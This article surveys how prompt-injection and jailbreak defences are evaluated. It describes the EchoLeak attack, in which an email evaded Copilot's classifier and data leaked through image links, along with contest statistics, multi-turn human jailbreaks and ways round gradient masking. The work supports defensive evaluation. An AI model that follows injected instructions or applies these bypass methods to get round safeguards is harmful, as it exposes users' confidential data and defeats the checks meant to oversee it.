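# How AI defences built against known attacks fare against unseen ones

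## Attacks, defences and how success is counted

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and automated assistants, act on the text they read, and people have found many ways to write text that makes a model act against the wishes of its developer or its user. Developers usually build a defence with particular attacks in mind, then test it on those attacks or closely related ones. The defence's performance against attacks its developers had never seen has to be measured separately, and it is often worse.

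*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs a well-documented attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that reads an employee's email and files and answers questions about them. Researchers at the firm Aim Security worked out the attack in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions meant for Copilot. Microsoft screened such messages with a classifier, a program that sorts text into suspicious and harmless. According to Reddy and Gujral, the classifier would have caught an email that openly addressed Copilot and told it to drop its earlier instructions. The email that got through read like a routine request to the employee and gave a bureaucratic-sounding reason why nobody should cite it afterwards.

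Later, the employee asks Copilot a question. Copilot adds the email and internal documents to its working text, and its answer includes an image whose web address contains confidential data. The employee's browser fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to the attacker. Two further safeguards should have stopped this. One removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed an alternative way of writing them. The other restricted images to approved domains, but one of those domains hosted a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch outside addresses on request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the public disclosure, and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it against customers.

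Microsoft (2025) describes Prompt Shields, the classifier it offers customers for this purpose, as "trained on known prompt injection techniques" and continually updated as new ones appear. Microsoft probably trained Copilot's own classifier the same way. If so, the EchoLeak email got past it because the email looked too little like the training examples.

### The vocabulary of attack

The EchoLeak email is a prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in data a model reads in order to redirect it. This works because language models take in instructions and data through one channel, as the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes in its taxonomy of attacks, so they can mistake a sentence in an email or web page for a command. NIST's glossary calls this kind of injection "indirect" and also lists a "direct" kind, which the user types in. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the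 user, who wants the model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. The adversarial example, a term best known from image recognition, is a precursor of both. It is an input modified so that a model misclassifies it or misbehaves, such as a photograph with pixel changes too small for a person to notice.

A threat model sets out what attackers want, what they know, what they can do and what resources they have. For EchoLeak, Reddy and Gujral assume an outsider who can email the company but cannot query Copilot, and a victim who uses Copilot at least occasionally. Other threat models give the attacker more. NIST's scale runs from the white-box attacker, who has full knowledge of the model and its training data, to the black-box attacker, who can do little more than submit queries and see the outputs. A defence that holds against a black-box attacker may fail immediately against a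 white-box one, so a claim of robustness means little unless it specifies the attacker. Red-teaming is an authorised attack in which a system's owner or an evaluator tries to find its weaknesses before anyone else does.

### Four places for a defence

Developers can put a defence in the prompt, in the model's training, in a filter or in the design of the surrounding system.

- Prompt: the developer adds standing instructions, or marks outside text so that the model can tell it from the user's request. Microsoft's Spotlighting technique does the marking with random delimiters, with a special character between the words, or by encoding the whole text.
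- Model training: the developer trains the model on attack inputs paired with the correct response, which is called adversarial training, or teaches it more generally to rank the developer's instructions above text that arrives from elsewhere.
- Filter: a separate program inspects what enters or leaves the model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. It may be a small text classifier, a second language model with orders to look for injections, or a probe on the first model's internal activations.
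- System design: the developer limits what a hijacked model could do, for example by withholding permissions, blocking outbound links, or having the user approve each email before it goes out.

Microsoft classes prompts and classifiers as probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed. It prefers deterministic defences where they exist, because they guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model does. But the guarantee covers only what the defence is written to block. The EchoLeak researchers bypassed two fixed rules in Copilot, its link filter and its list of approved domains.

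### Attempts, scenarios and tries

The standard measure of a defence is the attack success rate, which is the number of successes divided by the number of chances the attacker had. Both numbers are harder to count than they seem.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest in which participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a message its user had not asked for. An email succeeded only if it turned up in the assistant's search of the mailbox, got past whatever detector was in place, and triggered the email tool with the right recipient and content. In the first phase, teams made 370,724 submissions. About 180,000 of them reached the model undetected, 7,200 of those triggered the tool, and 3,000 got every detail right, a success rate of 0.8% per attempt.

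The success rate is higher when it counts teams instead of attempts. At the last of the contest's four levels, where the attacker had to extract a figure from another email, 60% of the teams that tried to beat the text classifier guarding GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, eventually did so. The per-attempt rate is broader, since it pools every model, level and defence in the phase, but much of the gap comes from counting teams instead of attempts. Teams that beat the classifier at that level had made about 55 submissions on average before their first success. A team with 55 failures and then a success counts as successful in the team rate, though only one of its 56 attempts worked. Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the team measure because the raw rate depends on where the teams happened to spend their effort. The team measure is also more useful to a company that wants to know whether a determined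 attacker will get in.

In the contest, the detectors flagged about 183,000 submissions, of which 21,400 had made the assistant do everything the attacker wanted. Without the detectors, about 6.6% of all submissions would have succeeded. This is the undefended baseline, the success rate of the same attack on the same system without the defence. A defence can't be judged by a low success rate without this baseline, since a rate of 0.8% would be little improvement on a baseline of 1%. The contest baseline probably understates the danger, because teams were writing for assistants with detectors. Emails that evaded detection triggered the tool far less often (4%) than those that were caught (19%), which suggests that disguising an attack makes it less effective.

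Evaluators of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with software tools, often count the scenarios in which an attack succeeds. In *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a technical post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each scenario pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one hidden in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious one. Across five malicious tasks, attacks succeeded 57% of the time on average, but some tasks had far higher success rates than others. The tasks ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger up to emailing out the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, and the average doesn't account for these differences in harm.

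The number of tries matters as well. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 attempts succeeds is 98%. The figure of 392 comes from a published comparison that Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. In that comparison, one jailbreak method scored 89% on a Llama 2 model, and GCG, which searches automatically for a string of characters to append to the request, scored 31%. The experimenters sampled 392 answers to each request for the first method and judged the most promising, but they judged only a single answer for GCG. The two scores therefore don't show which method is better. CAISI saw a smaller rise, from 57% to 80%, when it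 ran each of its five tasks 25 times.

### Who decides what counts as a success

In the email contest, a computer could check each success by testing whether the tool call had the right contents. Jailbreaks are harder to score because the grader has to decide whether a model's answer is harmful. With thousands of answers to grade, researchers usually use a program called a judge.

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave eight such judges the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models had produced under the GCG attack. The success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, depending on the judge and the model. A human annotator found no real difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. One judge rated the older model more vulnerable, but the gap did not survive statistical correction. Another rated the newer model more vulnerable, and that gap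 did survive, but this judge was flagging refusals that mentioned bombs. The cutoff can also change the result when the judge stays the same. On one five-point harm scale, the success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above were counted and 1.3% when only 5s were.

The human labels came from one person, so they are a reference point more than ground truth. All eight judges did agree that a second attack, which disables refusal inside the model itself, was more successful than GCG, by 58 to 91 percentage points. A gap that large between two attacks will survive a change of judge, but a gap of three points may not. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, only five had worked out their own definition of harm.

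Chouldechova and colleagues give the arithmetic of judge error. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

For a good defence α is small, so the second term makes up most of the reported rate. If the true rate is 1%, a judge that recognises 90% of successes and miscounts 5% of failures as successes will report about 6%. The error can also differ between attacks. Attacks that append strings of gibberish may push a model into rambling answers, which judges are prone to score as harmful, so two equally strong attacks can get different scores. The evaluation can also be circular. *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which a defence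 gets a perfect score by construction because it runs the judge internally and withholds every answer the judge marks as harmful.

### The cost on harmless inputs

A filter that blocks every message has an attack success rate of zero but is useless, so every defence also needs a second score, the false-positive rate, which is the share of harmless inputs it blocks. Most filters assign each input a number and block those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more harmless inputs. Attack success rates are therefore comparable only between filters with similar false-positive rates. For the email contest, Abdelnabi and colleagues tuned each classifier to keep its false-positive rate below 5% on a set of harmless texts. At that limit, an assistant that reads 200 ordinary emails a day could still raise as many as ten false alarms.

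A filter's measured false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless prompts the tester picks. The NotInject dataset consists of innocent prompts seeded with words that are common in attacks. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that one filter, Granite, blocked 1.77% of NotInject prompts with one such word and 10.62% of those with three. The groups are small (the percentages imply about 113 prompts each, so false alarms rose from 2 to 12), but Qwen3Guard and WildGuard show the same trend. According to *PIDS-Bench* (2026), which draws its harmless prompts from public collections instead, NotInject's creators warned that tests with planted trigger words might underestimate false alarms on realistic text. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) also found that high rejection rates for attacks can hide serious failures on harmless requests.

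### A test set that fights back

Engineers normally test a machine-learning model on examples drawn from the same source as its future inputs. Birds don't try to fool a model that identifies them, so if it gets 1% of the test photographs wrong, it should get about 1% of next month's photographs wrong, provided the cameras and the birds stay roughly the same.

NIST lists control over the test data among an attacker's capabilities. When an attacker has that control, an average over past inputs no longer predicts how well a defence will work. The relevant quantity is closer to a maximum, the success rate of the best attack that the threat model allows. If a filter fails on 1% of inputs, an attacker will look for one of those inputs and send it repeatedly.

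Researchers studying image classifiers could limit which attacks they considered. They agreed, for instance, that an attacker might change each pixel by no more than 8 parts in 255, and then used the model's own gradients to search for the worst case within that limit. Rando and colleagues point out that even this simplified problem remains largely unsolved after a decade. Language models have no comparable limit, because any text might be an attack. Automated search over text also works poorly, and at the time of their paper human experts were still finding stronger attacks than algorithms were. A tester can therefore report only the strongest attack found so far, which may be much weaker than the strongest possible attack.

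NIST notes that no information-theoretic security proofs exist for widely used machine-learning algorithms, so developers mostly adopt defences because they appear to work in practice. That usually means they work against known attacks, the ones the defender had while designing, training or tuning the defence. Meta SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, let through fewer than 5% of attacks on earlier benchmarks, but 32% succeeded when Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their contest against it. A low success rate for known attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how a defence will fare against new ones.

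## Who moves first, and what each comparison shows

Known attacks are a poor guide largely because of the order in which attackers and defenders choose. The defender starts with a known attack, A1, and builds a defence, D, probably checking it against A1 along the way. Once the defender stops changing D, a tester runs a held-back attack, A2.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that a defender gains a lot if the attacker has to go first. If attackers generate their inputs without consulting the defender's model, the inputs follow a stable statistical pattern, which the defender can learn by collecting samples and training on them. If attackers do consult the model, their inputs change whenever the model does, so there is no stable pattern to learn. This had already happened with adversarial images. Several groups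 built detectors that picked up statistical traces of existing attacks, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner then broke many of them.

S(A, D) is the success rate of attack A against defence D, and S(A, none) is its success rate with no defence. Two values of S are comparable only if everything except the attack and the defence stays the same. For their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) recorded each attack result with the target model, the judge, the attacker's assumed access and the number of attempts.

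### A worked example

The numbers in this table are invented.

| | A1 (known) | A2 (held back) | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| Defence X | 2% | 35% | 35% |
| Defence Y | 30% | 5% | 30% |

A developer who tests only A1 will choose X, which looks fifteen times better than Y. But an attacker who can use either attack will succeed 35% of the time against X, using A2, and 30% of the time against Y, using A1. Y therefore has the lower worst-case attack success rate.

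If attackers pick their method without looking at the defence, the better choice depends on how common each attack is. X lets through fewer attacks than Y when A1 makes up more than about 52% of the total, so a company that mostly faces people pasting in old prompts might reasonably prefer X.

An attacker may also try both attacks on the same target. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) recommends taking the most successful attack on each input, then averaging. This gives a success rate of between 30% and 35% under Y and between 35% and 37% under X, depending on how often both attacks succeed in the same cases. Y is therefore at least as good as X against this attacker, whatever the overlap.

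### The cost of moving first

Suppose the attacker has to commit first and the defender can reply. If the attacker chooses A1, the defender picks X and holds it to 2%. If the attacker chooses A2, the defender picks Y and holds it to 5%. The attacker's better option is A2, so the outcome is 5%.

When the order is reversed, the defender commits first. If it chooses X, the attacker replies with A2 and gets 35%. If it chooses Y, the attacker replies with A1 and gets 30%. The defender can therefore guarantee no better than 30%. The change in order alone makes the defender's result 25 percentage points worse.

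In symbols, the first outcome is the maximum over attacks of the minimum over defences, and the second is the minimum over defences of the maximum over attacks. The first can never exceed the second:

max_A min_D S(A, D) ≤ min_D max_A S(A, D)

To see why, take any attack A and any defence D. A's lowest success rate against any defence is at most S(A, D), and the highest success rate of any attack against D is at least S(A, D). So no attack's lowest success rate is greater than the highest success rate against any defence. The inequality follows because its two sides are the largest of those lowest rates and the smallest of those highest rates. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give the same inequality for two-player games in which one player's loss is the other's gain, and identify the key question as when the two sides of the inequality are equal.

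They are unequal in the example because, whichever pair of choices the players make, one player would do better by switching. The attacker's best reply to X is A2, the defender's best reply to A2 is Y, the attacker's best reply to Y is A1, and the defender's best reply to A1 is X. *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) defines a pure Nash equilibrium, for attacks on classifiers, as an attack and a classifier that are each the best reply to the other. The table contains no such pair.

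A defender can recover some of the loss by choosing at random. Suppose a program picks a defence at random for each incoming message, with a 43% chance of X and a 57% chance of Y. Both attacks then succeed about 18% of the time, and an attacker who knows the odds but not the draw can't improve on that by switching between them. An attacker who must move first can guarantee the same 18% by randomly mixing A1 and A2. Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) proved in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* that randomising removes the disadvantage of moving first for classifiers whose attackers can alter each input only within a set distance. In their small example, an attacker can make either of two classifiers wrong on every input, but choosing between the classifiers by coin toss lowers the error rate to 75%.

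How much randomising helps in practice depends on whether one attack can beat several defences. In *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) tested attacks and defences on a standard set of small photographs. On average, only 21.62% of the images built to fool one defence also fooled another, so a mixture of defences could do better than any single one. But they also designed a new attack that targets several defences at once. In the invented example, an attack A3 that worked against both X and Y would undo the 18% guarantee. An attacker who can retry also gets a new random draw of the defence each time.

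A company that releases a chatbot has usually moved first, since attackers can then study it for as long as they like. Secrecy offers limited help. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) adopt Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works. They allow the defender a small secret if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Fresh random draws qualify, but a fixed hidden number added to every output does not, because an attacker can work it out by subtraction.

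Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The same order can recur within a conversation. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) models the chatbot as committing to a reply, which the user reads before writing the next prompt. Steering a suspicious role-play request towards a harmless topic can give the user a better opening for the next message, even if the reply looks safe.

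The defender can sometimes move again, as Microsoft did when it fixed Copilot on its own servers. Gilmer and colleagues cite a distinction between reactive defences, which adapt to current attacks, and proactive ones, which have to anticipate future attacks. In the example, a reactive defender reaches 5% only if it recognises A2 and switches to Y before the attacker switches to A1.

### Three meanings of "succeeds more often"

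When a tester reports that the held-back attack succeeded more often, the statement can mean three different things.

| Claim | In symbols | Under defence X |
|---|---|---|
| A2 does better than A1 against the defence | S(A2, D) > S(A1, D) | True: 35% against 2% |
| A2 does as well with the defence as without it | S(A2, D) = S(A2, none) | False: 35% against 40% |
| A2 does better with the defence than without it | S(A2, D) > S(A2, none) | False: 35% against 40% |

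X stopped one in eight of the A2 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. This is weak compared with its result on A1, where it stopped 58 out of every 60, but it is still some help. We can't tell how much X helps just by comparing the success rates of A1 and A2 against it, which were 2% and 35%. If A2 had succeeded 95% of the time with no defence, the same 35% would mean that X had stopped nearly two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

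Published headline results often compare two attacks on the same defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attack success rates above 90% against most of the 12 language-model defences it tested. For the majority of the 12, the originally published rates were near zero. This is strong evidence that the original tests were too easy. Judging whether a defence helped at all against the new attack also requires that attack's success rate without the defence.

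Nasr and colleagues compare a defended model with an undefended one in their test of Data Sentinel, a detector that prompts a language model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the detector flags the text as a prompt injection. They trained an attacking model by trial and error to write text that got past this check and switched the target model from one classification task to another, such as from judging sentiment to spotting spam. The target then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, which they describe as comparable to an undefended model. The defence therefore made little or no difference to the attack on these tasks.

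A tester needs a large enough sample to call two rates "comparable". With 100 attempts in each condition, the difference between the invented rates of 35% and 40% would be smaller than its standard error of about 7 points, and the tester could easily conclude that X did nothing against A2. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester would need roughly 1,500 attempts with the defence and 1,500 without it.

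Thermometer encoding, an older image defence, did not help on its own and weakened another defence when the two were combined. It replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros that fills up like the column in a thermometer. Under its designers' own attack, the classifier was still 50% accurate. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner built a stronger attack that cut accuracy to 0% within the same limit on pixel changes, and they found no measurable improvement over a standard model. The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The stronger attack cut this to 30%, while a model with adversarial training alone kept about 50%.

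Adding the encoding therefore made an adversarially trained model easier to fool. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner say this happened because the designers trained the combined model against their own, weaker attack, so it never adapted to a stronger one. The combined model still did better than one with no defence, so adding the encoding did harm only in comparison with adversarial training alone.

When an attacker writes A2 specifically for D, the disguises it uses can weaken it, as seems to have happened in the LLMail-Inject contest. S(A2, none) may then understate what the attacker could have done without the defence. A fairer comparison uses the best available attack in each condition. In the invented example, that is A1 at 60% with no defence and A2 at 35% under X. By this measure, X lowers the success rate by 25 points, far more than its effect on A2 alone, and Y lowers it by 30.

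### Fixed attacks and adaptive attacks

A held-back attack may be static, meaning nobody adjusted it to the defence under test. It might be a set of prompts the developer left out of training, or an attack another group published afterwards. A static attack tests generalisation, or whether a defence built on some attacks also works on others.

To draw a conclusion about attacks beyond the ones tested, a tester has to state the range of attacks being sampled, such as single-message English role-play jailbreaks, and sample fairly from it. The relevant sample size is the number of different attacks. From a thousand prompts written from one template, a tester learns that template's success rate precisely but learns very little about any other template. If a defence holds against ten attack families drawn at random from the stated range, that result is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence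 level, with the defence failing against about a quarter of the families in that range.

For language models, even the range of possible attacks is hard to state, since any text might be an attack. Rando and colleagues add that truly separate test sets hardly exist any more, because developers train models on enormous amounts of text, where similar or identical material can appear many times. A jailbreak that the defender never used may still have been in the model's training data. An attack first written after the developer finished training avoids that problem.

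An adaptive attack instead tests whether the defence left a weakness in place or created a new one. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner define it as an attack built after the defender has completely specified the defence, using knowledge of that defence and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then repairs the defence, the attacker has to account for the repaired version. The researchers compare a final adaptive attack to the last evaluation of a model on its test data.

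Running an old attack against a new defence is no substitute for designing an attack against that defence. Carlini and colleagues give the example of gradient masking, in which a defence distorts the gradients that an attack uses to find inputs that fool the model. The search then fails, although those inputs still exist, and an attacker who understands the defence can find them by querying the model or by using a different mathematical objective. For the 2020 tutorial *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, researchers read each defence's paper for reasons the defence might fail, studied its source code, and then built attacks to test their guesses.

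Replaying a successful adaptive input on the undefended system helps to show whether the defence left an existing weakness in place or created a new one. If the input works there too, the weakness was already present. If it works only when the defence is switched on, the defence created the weakness. For instance, an attacker might get a model to follow an instruction by disguising it as a message from the filter.

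One successful adaptive attack is enough to refute a claim that a defence stops every attack in its threat model. It doesn't measure how often ordinary users will break the defence, because the tester searched for an attack that works and may have had knowledge, money or time that most attackers lack. Carlini and colleagues insist that an attack outside the stated threat model does not count as a break. If a developer claims only that a defence stops malicious emails from outsiders, an attack by an employee who can edit the assistant's instructions may be worth publishing, but it doesn't refute the developer's claim.

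Carlini and colleagues consider tests against non-adaptive attacks to be of "very limited utility". That seems right for claims about determined attackers. But for a company whose attackers mostly copy prompts from the internet, a fixed held-back attack may estimate next month's losses better than an attack that took a specialist weeks to build. Nasr and colleagues broke every detector they tried, but still think detectors are worth having because they block some unsophisticated attacks.

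### Why failed attacks don't prove security

The table's worst-case column covers only two attacks. Adding a third can only raise the worst case or leave it unchanged, so even a row of zeros does not limit how successful an untested attack might be.

Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, describes the asymmetry this creates in computer security generally. A successful attack shows that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. Herley adds that no one can refute a claim that some precaution is necessary. If a company drops a filter and suffers no attack, someone can always reply that the attack has yet to come. It is therefore much easier to show that a set of defences is inadequate than to show that one of them is unnecessary.

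In principle, a tester could find out whether a defence stops every attack by trying every permitted input, but there are far too many. GCG is an automated attack that appends a string of characters to a request. Nasr and colleagues note that it takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of 20 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads). If the model's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 strings of that length.

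Random sampling can miss rare failures that an attacker could find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random cases. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, so the system will almost certainly look perfect. An attacker who can search for the failure may need far fewer attempts than random testing would.

A failed attack is still evidence that a defence works, and how strong that evidence is depends on how likely the tester was to find a weakness if there was one. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the defence has a serious weakness. If a skilled team that would find such a weakness 80% of the time attacks the defence and fails, the chance falls to about 17%. If the developer instead replays an old set of prompts that would expose such a weakness only 10% of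 the time, and they fail too, the chance falls only to about 47%. Nasr and colleagues want evaluators to try as hard as they can to break a defence, because the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) compares this with the philosophy of science. Karl Popper held that scientific theories improve when someone finds a counterexample, and Imre Lakatos argued the same for mathematical theorems. On this view, a security claim is a conjecture that its makers revise after each successful attack. The claim must be specific enough for an attack to contradict it, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues want every defence to come with a threat model.

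A proof of security would have to cover every attack the threat model allows, including those nobody has thought of. Cryptographers define security this way, typically against all attackers with limited computing power. Rando and colleagues see little hope of doing the same for today's language-model defences, partly because researchers have no formal definition of the attacker's goal.

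## Why a defence fits the attack it was built on

A defence that does better against known attacks than against new ones may have become specialised in the known attacks, or its score may be misleading. A tester needs different checks to tell these cases apart.

### Picking the lowest score

Developers usually try several system prompts, filter thresholds or training runs, test each version of the defence against the known attack, and keep the one with the lowest attack success rate. That version is probably better than average, but chance probably also pushed its measured rate below its true rate, an error statisticians call selection bias.

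The bias is easiest to see when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer tries 20 of them, each with a true attack success rate of 10%, and runs 50 attempts against each. For any one version, the chance of at most one success in 50 attempts is

0.9^50 + 50 × 0.1 × 0.9^49 ≈ 0.034

A measured rate of 2% or less is therefore unlikely for any particular version. But the chance that at least one of the 20 does this well is

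1 − (1 − 0.034)^20 ≈ 0.50

About half the time, then, the developer will pick a defence that seems to let through at most 2% of attacks but really lets through 10%. The chosen version's measured rate averages about 3% and is zero in roughly one case in ten. More testing reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. With 500 attempts per version, the chosen version's measured rate would still average only about 7.5%.

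If the developer reruns the same kind of attack on the chosen version with new prompts, the expected success rate is 10%, even though the attack is no stronger. This can spoil a comparison between a known attack and a held-back one, because selection alone could produce a rise from 2% to 10% that looks like a failure to generalise.

To check for selection bias, a tester can run new examples of the known attack on the finished defence, alongside the held-back attack. The difference between the old and new results for the known attack estimates the bias. Any remaining difference between the two attacks needs another explanation. The new sample has to be fairly large, since a rate of 10% measured on 50 attempts has a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

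*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a shared test for jailbreaks and defences, includes a similar safeguard. It lists 510 harmful behaviours that an attacker might try to get from a model. Developers may tune their methods on 100 of them, but not on the other 410 or on anything that means the same. Mazeika and colleagues also recommend scoring the final results with a judge that the developer did not use during development, because several earlier papers had reported the same score that their method was optimising. However, the split covers only the harmful behaviours, not the attack methods.

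Language models give developers more settings to choose from. Mazeika and colleagues found that the length of the answer being scored could change the attack success rate by up to 30% under earlier, simple text-matching measures. They fixed the length at 512 tokens for everyone. A developer who chose it after seeing the results would add another layer of selection. Rando and colleagues also point out that companies often update the models they host without saying so. A tester should therefore run the known and held-back attacks at about the same time, or the model may have changed between them.

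### Learning what the attack looks like

Training can also make the defence itself too narrow. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse a set of attacks that all end in gibberish. The model could learn to recognise the harmful request or to refuse anything that ends in gibberish. Both rules fit the training examples, and the gibberish may be easier to detect. The model could similarly rely on a stock opening phrase, an unusual format or the length of the prompt.

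Mazeika and colleagues ran an early test of how far such training carries over to other attacks. They used a method they called R2D2 to train a small open model, Mistral 7B, to resist GCG, the automated search for a string to append to a request. GCG kept improving a pool of 180 attack prompts as the model changed, and the model was trained to give a fixed refusal in place of the compliant opening that GCG was trying to produce. The researchers compared the result with Zephyr 7B, a chat model that other developers had built from the same base without safety training.

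| Attack | How it finds a prompt | Success on Zephyr | Success on R2D2 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (used in training) | Searches for a string with the help of the model's gradients | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses templates that people wrote | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| AutoDAN | Repeatedly alters handwritten jailbreaks and keeps the best | 75.0% | 17.0% | 77% |
| Few-shot | A language model writes new prompts from earlier examples | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
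| PAIR | A language model rewrites its prompt after each reply | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP | A language model explores several rewrites and drops weak ones | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

R2D2 barely helped against TAP, although it looks close to a solution when tested on GCG alone. Mazeika and colleagues note that the gains were smallest for attacks unlike GCG, and suggest that developers may need to train on several kinds of attack.

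Shortcuts based on gibberish can't explain the whole table, because R2D2 also did well against human-written templates in ordinary language. Some of that improvement may have come from learning to refuse. Zephyr complied with about two-thirds of undisguised harmful requests, while R2D2 complied with 14.2%. A better baseline would have been the same model trained to refuse plain harmful requests, without any GCG prompts. Comparing R2D2 with that model would show what training on the attack had added.

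A defence can also fit a format of attack without being trained on any particular attack. *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) tested defences for Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, and excluded those trained against one attack. The reported success rates of the defences it tested came mainly from automated attacks that send a single message. The study instead gave experienced human red-teamers an ordinary chat window with no limit on messages. Up to three people tried to elicit each of 240 HarmBench behaviours, with at most 30 minutes each.

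Li and colleagues compared human attackers with six automated attacks, counting a behaviour as broken by the automated attacks if any of the six succeeded. Against RR, which disrupts the internal activity associated with harmful answers, the automated attacks succeeded on 8.3% of behaviours and the humans on 51.7%. Against LAT, which trains the model under worst-case changes to its internal activity, the figures were 10.0% and 75.4%. Against DERTA, which trains the model to refuse even partway through an answer, they were 68.3% and 87.9%.

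About 92% of the successful human jailbreaks took more than one message. Li and colleagues point out that developers often use short, single-request conversations to train models to refuse. Such training may not cover attacks that build up to the request through a series of harmless-looking messages.

The experiment doesn't isolate the number of messages as the cause. The humans differed from the automated attacks in skill, time and method, and nobody tested humans who could send only one message. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as a one-to-one comparison. They give no human success rate for the undefended Llama 3, so we can't tell how many jailbreaks the defences prevented. One red-teamer thought the model defended with LAT was only marginally harder to break than the normal one.

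Even so, the results show how a developer who looks only at automated attacks could choose the wrong defence. Li and colleagues also tested CYGNET, a closed system whose developers had reported a success rate of 0% for automated attacks. Human red-teamers succeeded against it 70.4% of the time, more often than they did against RR under the same procedure. The 0% isn't directly comparable with that figure, because it comes from a different test, possibly with a different system prompt.

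The red-teamers' notes suggest that at least one defence, RR, relied on particular words. Some reported that it produced gibberish when certain terms appeared, and that they could often avoid this by using other terms. Another complained that a harmless question about what doctors do could also produce gibberish once the answer mentioned disease. These impressions are informal, but they fit a defence that reacts to particular words, which should miss harmful requests that avoid those words and disrupt harmless exchanges that contain them.

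A tester can look for such shortcuts by changing a harmful request's wording, format or length without changing what it asks for. The tester should also put the suspected trigger into harmless requests. If the attack success rate rises in the first test and the false-positive rate rises in the second, the defence probably depends on the trigger. Li and colleagues suggest testing whether the number of messages matters by limiting human attackers to one message, or by condensing a successful conversation into one.

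### Hiding the weakness from the search

GCG's low success rate against R2D2 may have another explanation. GCG searches for text that makes a particular compliant opening more likely, and R2D2's training makes that opening less likely. Mazeika and colleagues show that GCG makes much less progress towards its objective on R2D2 than on the undefended model. R2D2 may have few remaining weaknesses of the kind GCG exploits, or those weaknesses may remain but GCG can no longer find them.

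Weaknesses hidden in this way would be a case of gradient masking, which researchers have studied most closely in image classifiers. An attack on a classifier usually works like this:

1. The attacker runs an image through the classifier and calculates its loss, a number that rises as the classifier becomes less confident in the correct answer.
2. The attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how a tiny change to each pixel would affect the loss.
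3. The attacker changes the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while staying within the permitted limit.
4. The attacker repeats the process, often hundreds or thousands of times, until the classifier makes a mistake.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves its rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the attacker has no direction to follow in step 3. But a larger change, still within the limit, may push many pixels to a different level and fool the classifier.

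*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways in which a defence can spoil the gradient, and a way around each:

- Shattered gradients: an operation such as rounding makes the gradient missing or wrong. The attacker runs the image through the real defence, but replaces the rounding with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The resulting direction is slightly wrong but still good enough over many steps.
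- Stochastic gradients: the defence changes the image at random, so a gradient from a single run is misleading. The attacker averages the gradient over many random changes.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients: the defence passes the image through a very long series of calculations, such as repeated attempts to clean it, and the gradient shrinks to almost nothing or becomes enormous. The attacker searches only among images that the cleaning would leave unchanged, which avoids having to calculate a gradient through it.

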